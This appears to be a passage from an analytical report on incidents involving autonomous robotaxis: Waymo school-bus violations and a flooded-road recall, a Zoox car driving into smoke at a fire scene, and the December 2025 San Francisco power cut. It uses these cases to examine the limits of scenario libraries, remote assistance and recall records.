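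In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents had occurred after the repair. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Its cars may still have committed violations, since the first known case did not lead to a citation. But at the earlier rate, more than four months of school term would have brought about 25 violations in Austin alone. If the cars met as many buses as before and the city kept issuing citations, the later changes have probably helped a good deal.

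None of the incidents under investigation involved a collision. The fault therefore did not affect Waymo's crash rate, which remained far below that of human drivers.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026), and nobody was hurt.

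The World Model scenes that Waymo presented in February included a flooded cul-de-sac. This is evidence that its engineers had considered floods, but not that they had tested this case or this software. A cul-de-sac is a slow street, whereas the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns higher-speed roads. The description "flooded road" fits both scenes, so a useful test would also need to specify the speed limit, the depth of the water and the distance at which the car can detect it.

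Waymo gives no cause in the filing. One possibility is that the software weighed the danger of the water against that of stopping in a fast lane, where another car might hit the Waymo from behind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a later Waymo recall that involved a similar conflict. Cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or because it failed to recognise the zones.

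The flood recall covers 3,791 vehicles and goes back to March 2022. If the weakness existed for that whole period, the fleet drove more than 200 million miles with it before this event led to a recall. Floods are rare even in real driving, and rarer still if a company keeps its cars away from bad weather.

Waymo first narrowed the ODD. On the day of the event, it changed its weather controls and maps to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. This change is easier to check than new software, because the company can see whether any car entered an excluded road. But it protects only against floods that can be predicted from the maps or weather data, and Waymo still has to fix how the cars respond to water they meet anyway. In May 2026 it was still developing the final remedy.

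### Smoke without cones

Two months after the flood, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. First responders put out traffic cones only after a remote worker had guided it backwards. Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles on public roads.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox says the repair improves an "existing capability" for detecting and responding to heavy smoke. The company also had measures for keeping its cars away from fires. A scenario library could easily contain smoke, fire engines and coned-off lanes as separate entries, but in this incident the smoke hid the emergency scene and no cones marked it.

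Fires produce smoke, so multiplying the separate frequencies of thick smoke and fire scenes would greatly underestimate how often they occur together. The same problem arises with the correlated values in a cut-in.

Zoox released the new software on 15 July, 25 days after the event. It found no similar case in its records, but does not report in the filing how it tested the repair. A fleet of 105 cars may not encounter another fire like this for a long time, so the lack of a second incident will be weak evidence that the repair works. For stronger evidence, Zoox would need track tests with real smoke, or a simulator whose smoke affects cameras and lidar as real smoke does.

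### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Some cars requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment and says that they worked in smaller power cuts.

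Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities commission a timeline. From noon, the cars handled dark traffic signals without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion.

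A remote assistance system can work for hours and then fail quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 19 a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 25, the backlog grows by five every minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. A simulation of one car at one dark junction would never include this delay, however many times engineers ran it. They would have to simulate the fleet, the remote staff and the traffic jam together.

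Most of the stops ended without harm, but a few had serious consequences. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

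The city says that during an emergency in June 2025, six months before the power cut, dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Monitoring had therefore already exposed part of the weakness, although the information was in the city's records rather than in a crash report.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault and called the event an "operational management failure". William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* that the cars could have kept moving without the extra human check. Dropping that check would end the queue, but it would also remove a protection against a car that misjudges a junction. The person checking can also be wrong, as in the Austin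 case.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also now tell its cars that an area has lost power, which should reduce the number of requests. The city wants operators to test their emergency plans in joint exercises, including some on the road. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the changes are sufficient. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars will cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and mobile networks as well as traffic lights, so a successful rehearsal of the December power cut would not be enough.

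### Failures that leave no public record

The companies had foreseen school buses, floods, fires and power cuts to some extent, and adding them to a scenario library would not have prevented these failures. A library entry shows that somebody thought of a situation, but whether the service can handle it has to be judged from how the whole service, including the current software and the people who support it, performs across the entry's range of values.

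These cases do not show that unlisted situations are a minor problem. Almost any event seems foreseeable once it has happened, and a company can more easily explain a fault in an existing feature than a danger it never considered. Five public cases are also far too few to compare how often each kind of failure occurs.

Whether a failure becomes public depends partly on whether it is recorded. The bus in the NTSB case had cameras to record vehicles that passed its stop arms, so the district could prove what happened. Similar failures near buses without cameras may never reach a regulator. The cameras also record human drivers, who committed the vast majority of Austin's thousands of stop-arm violations in the school year, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Comparing Waymo with human drivers would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

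Recall filings also leave out every fault that engineers repaired before release. Simulation catches some of these faults, as Waymo found when it replayed recorded drives. Suppose one company's software contains 200 serious faults and testing catches 195, while another's contains 20 and testing catches 15. Both companies will eventually have five recalls, although the first caught 97.5% of its faults and the second only 75%. To tell them apart, a regulator would need a record of each fault found before release, how serious it was and which test found it.
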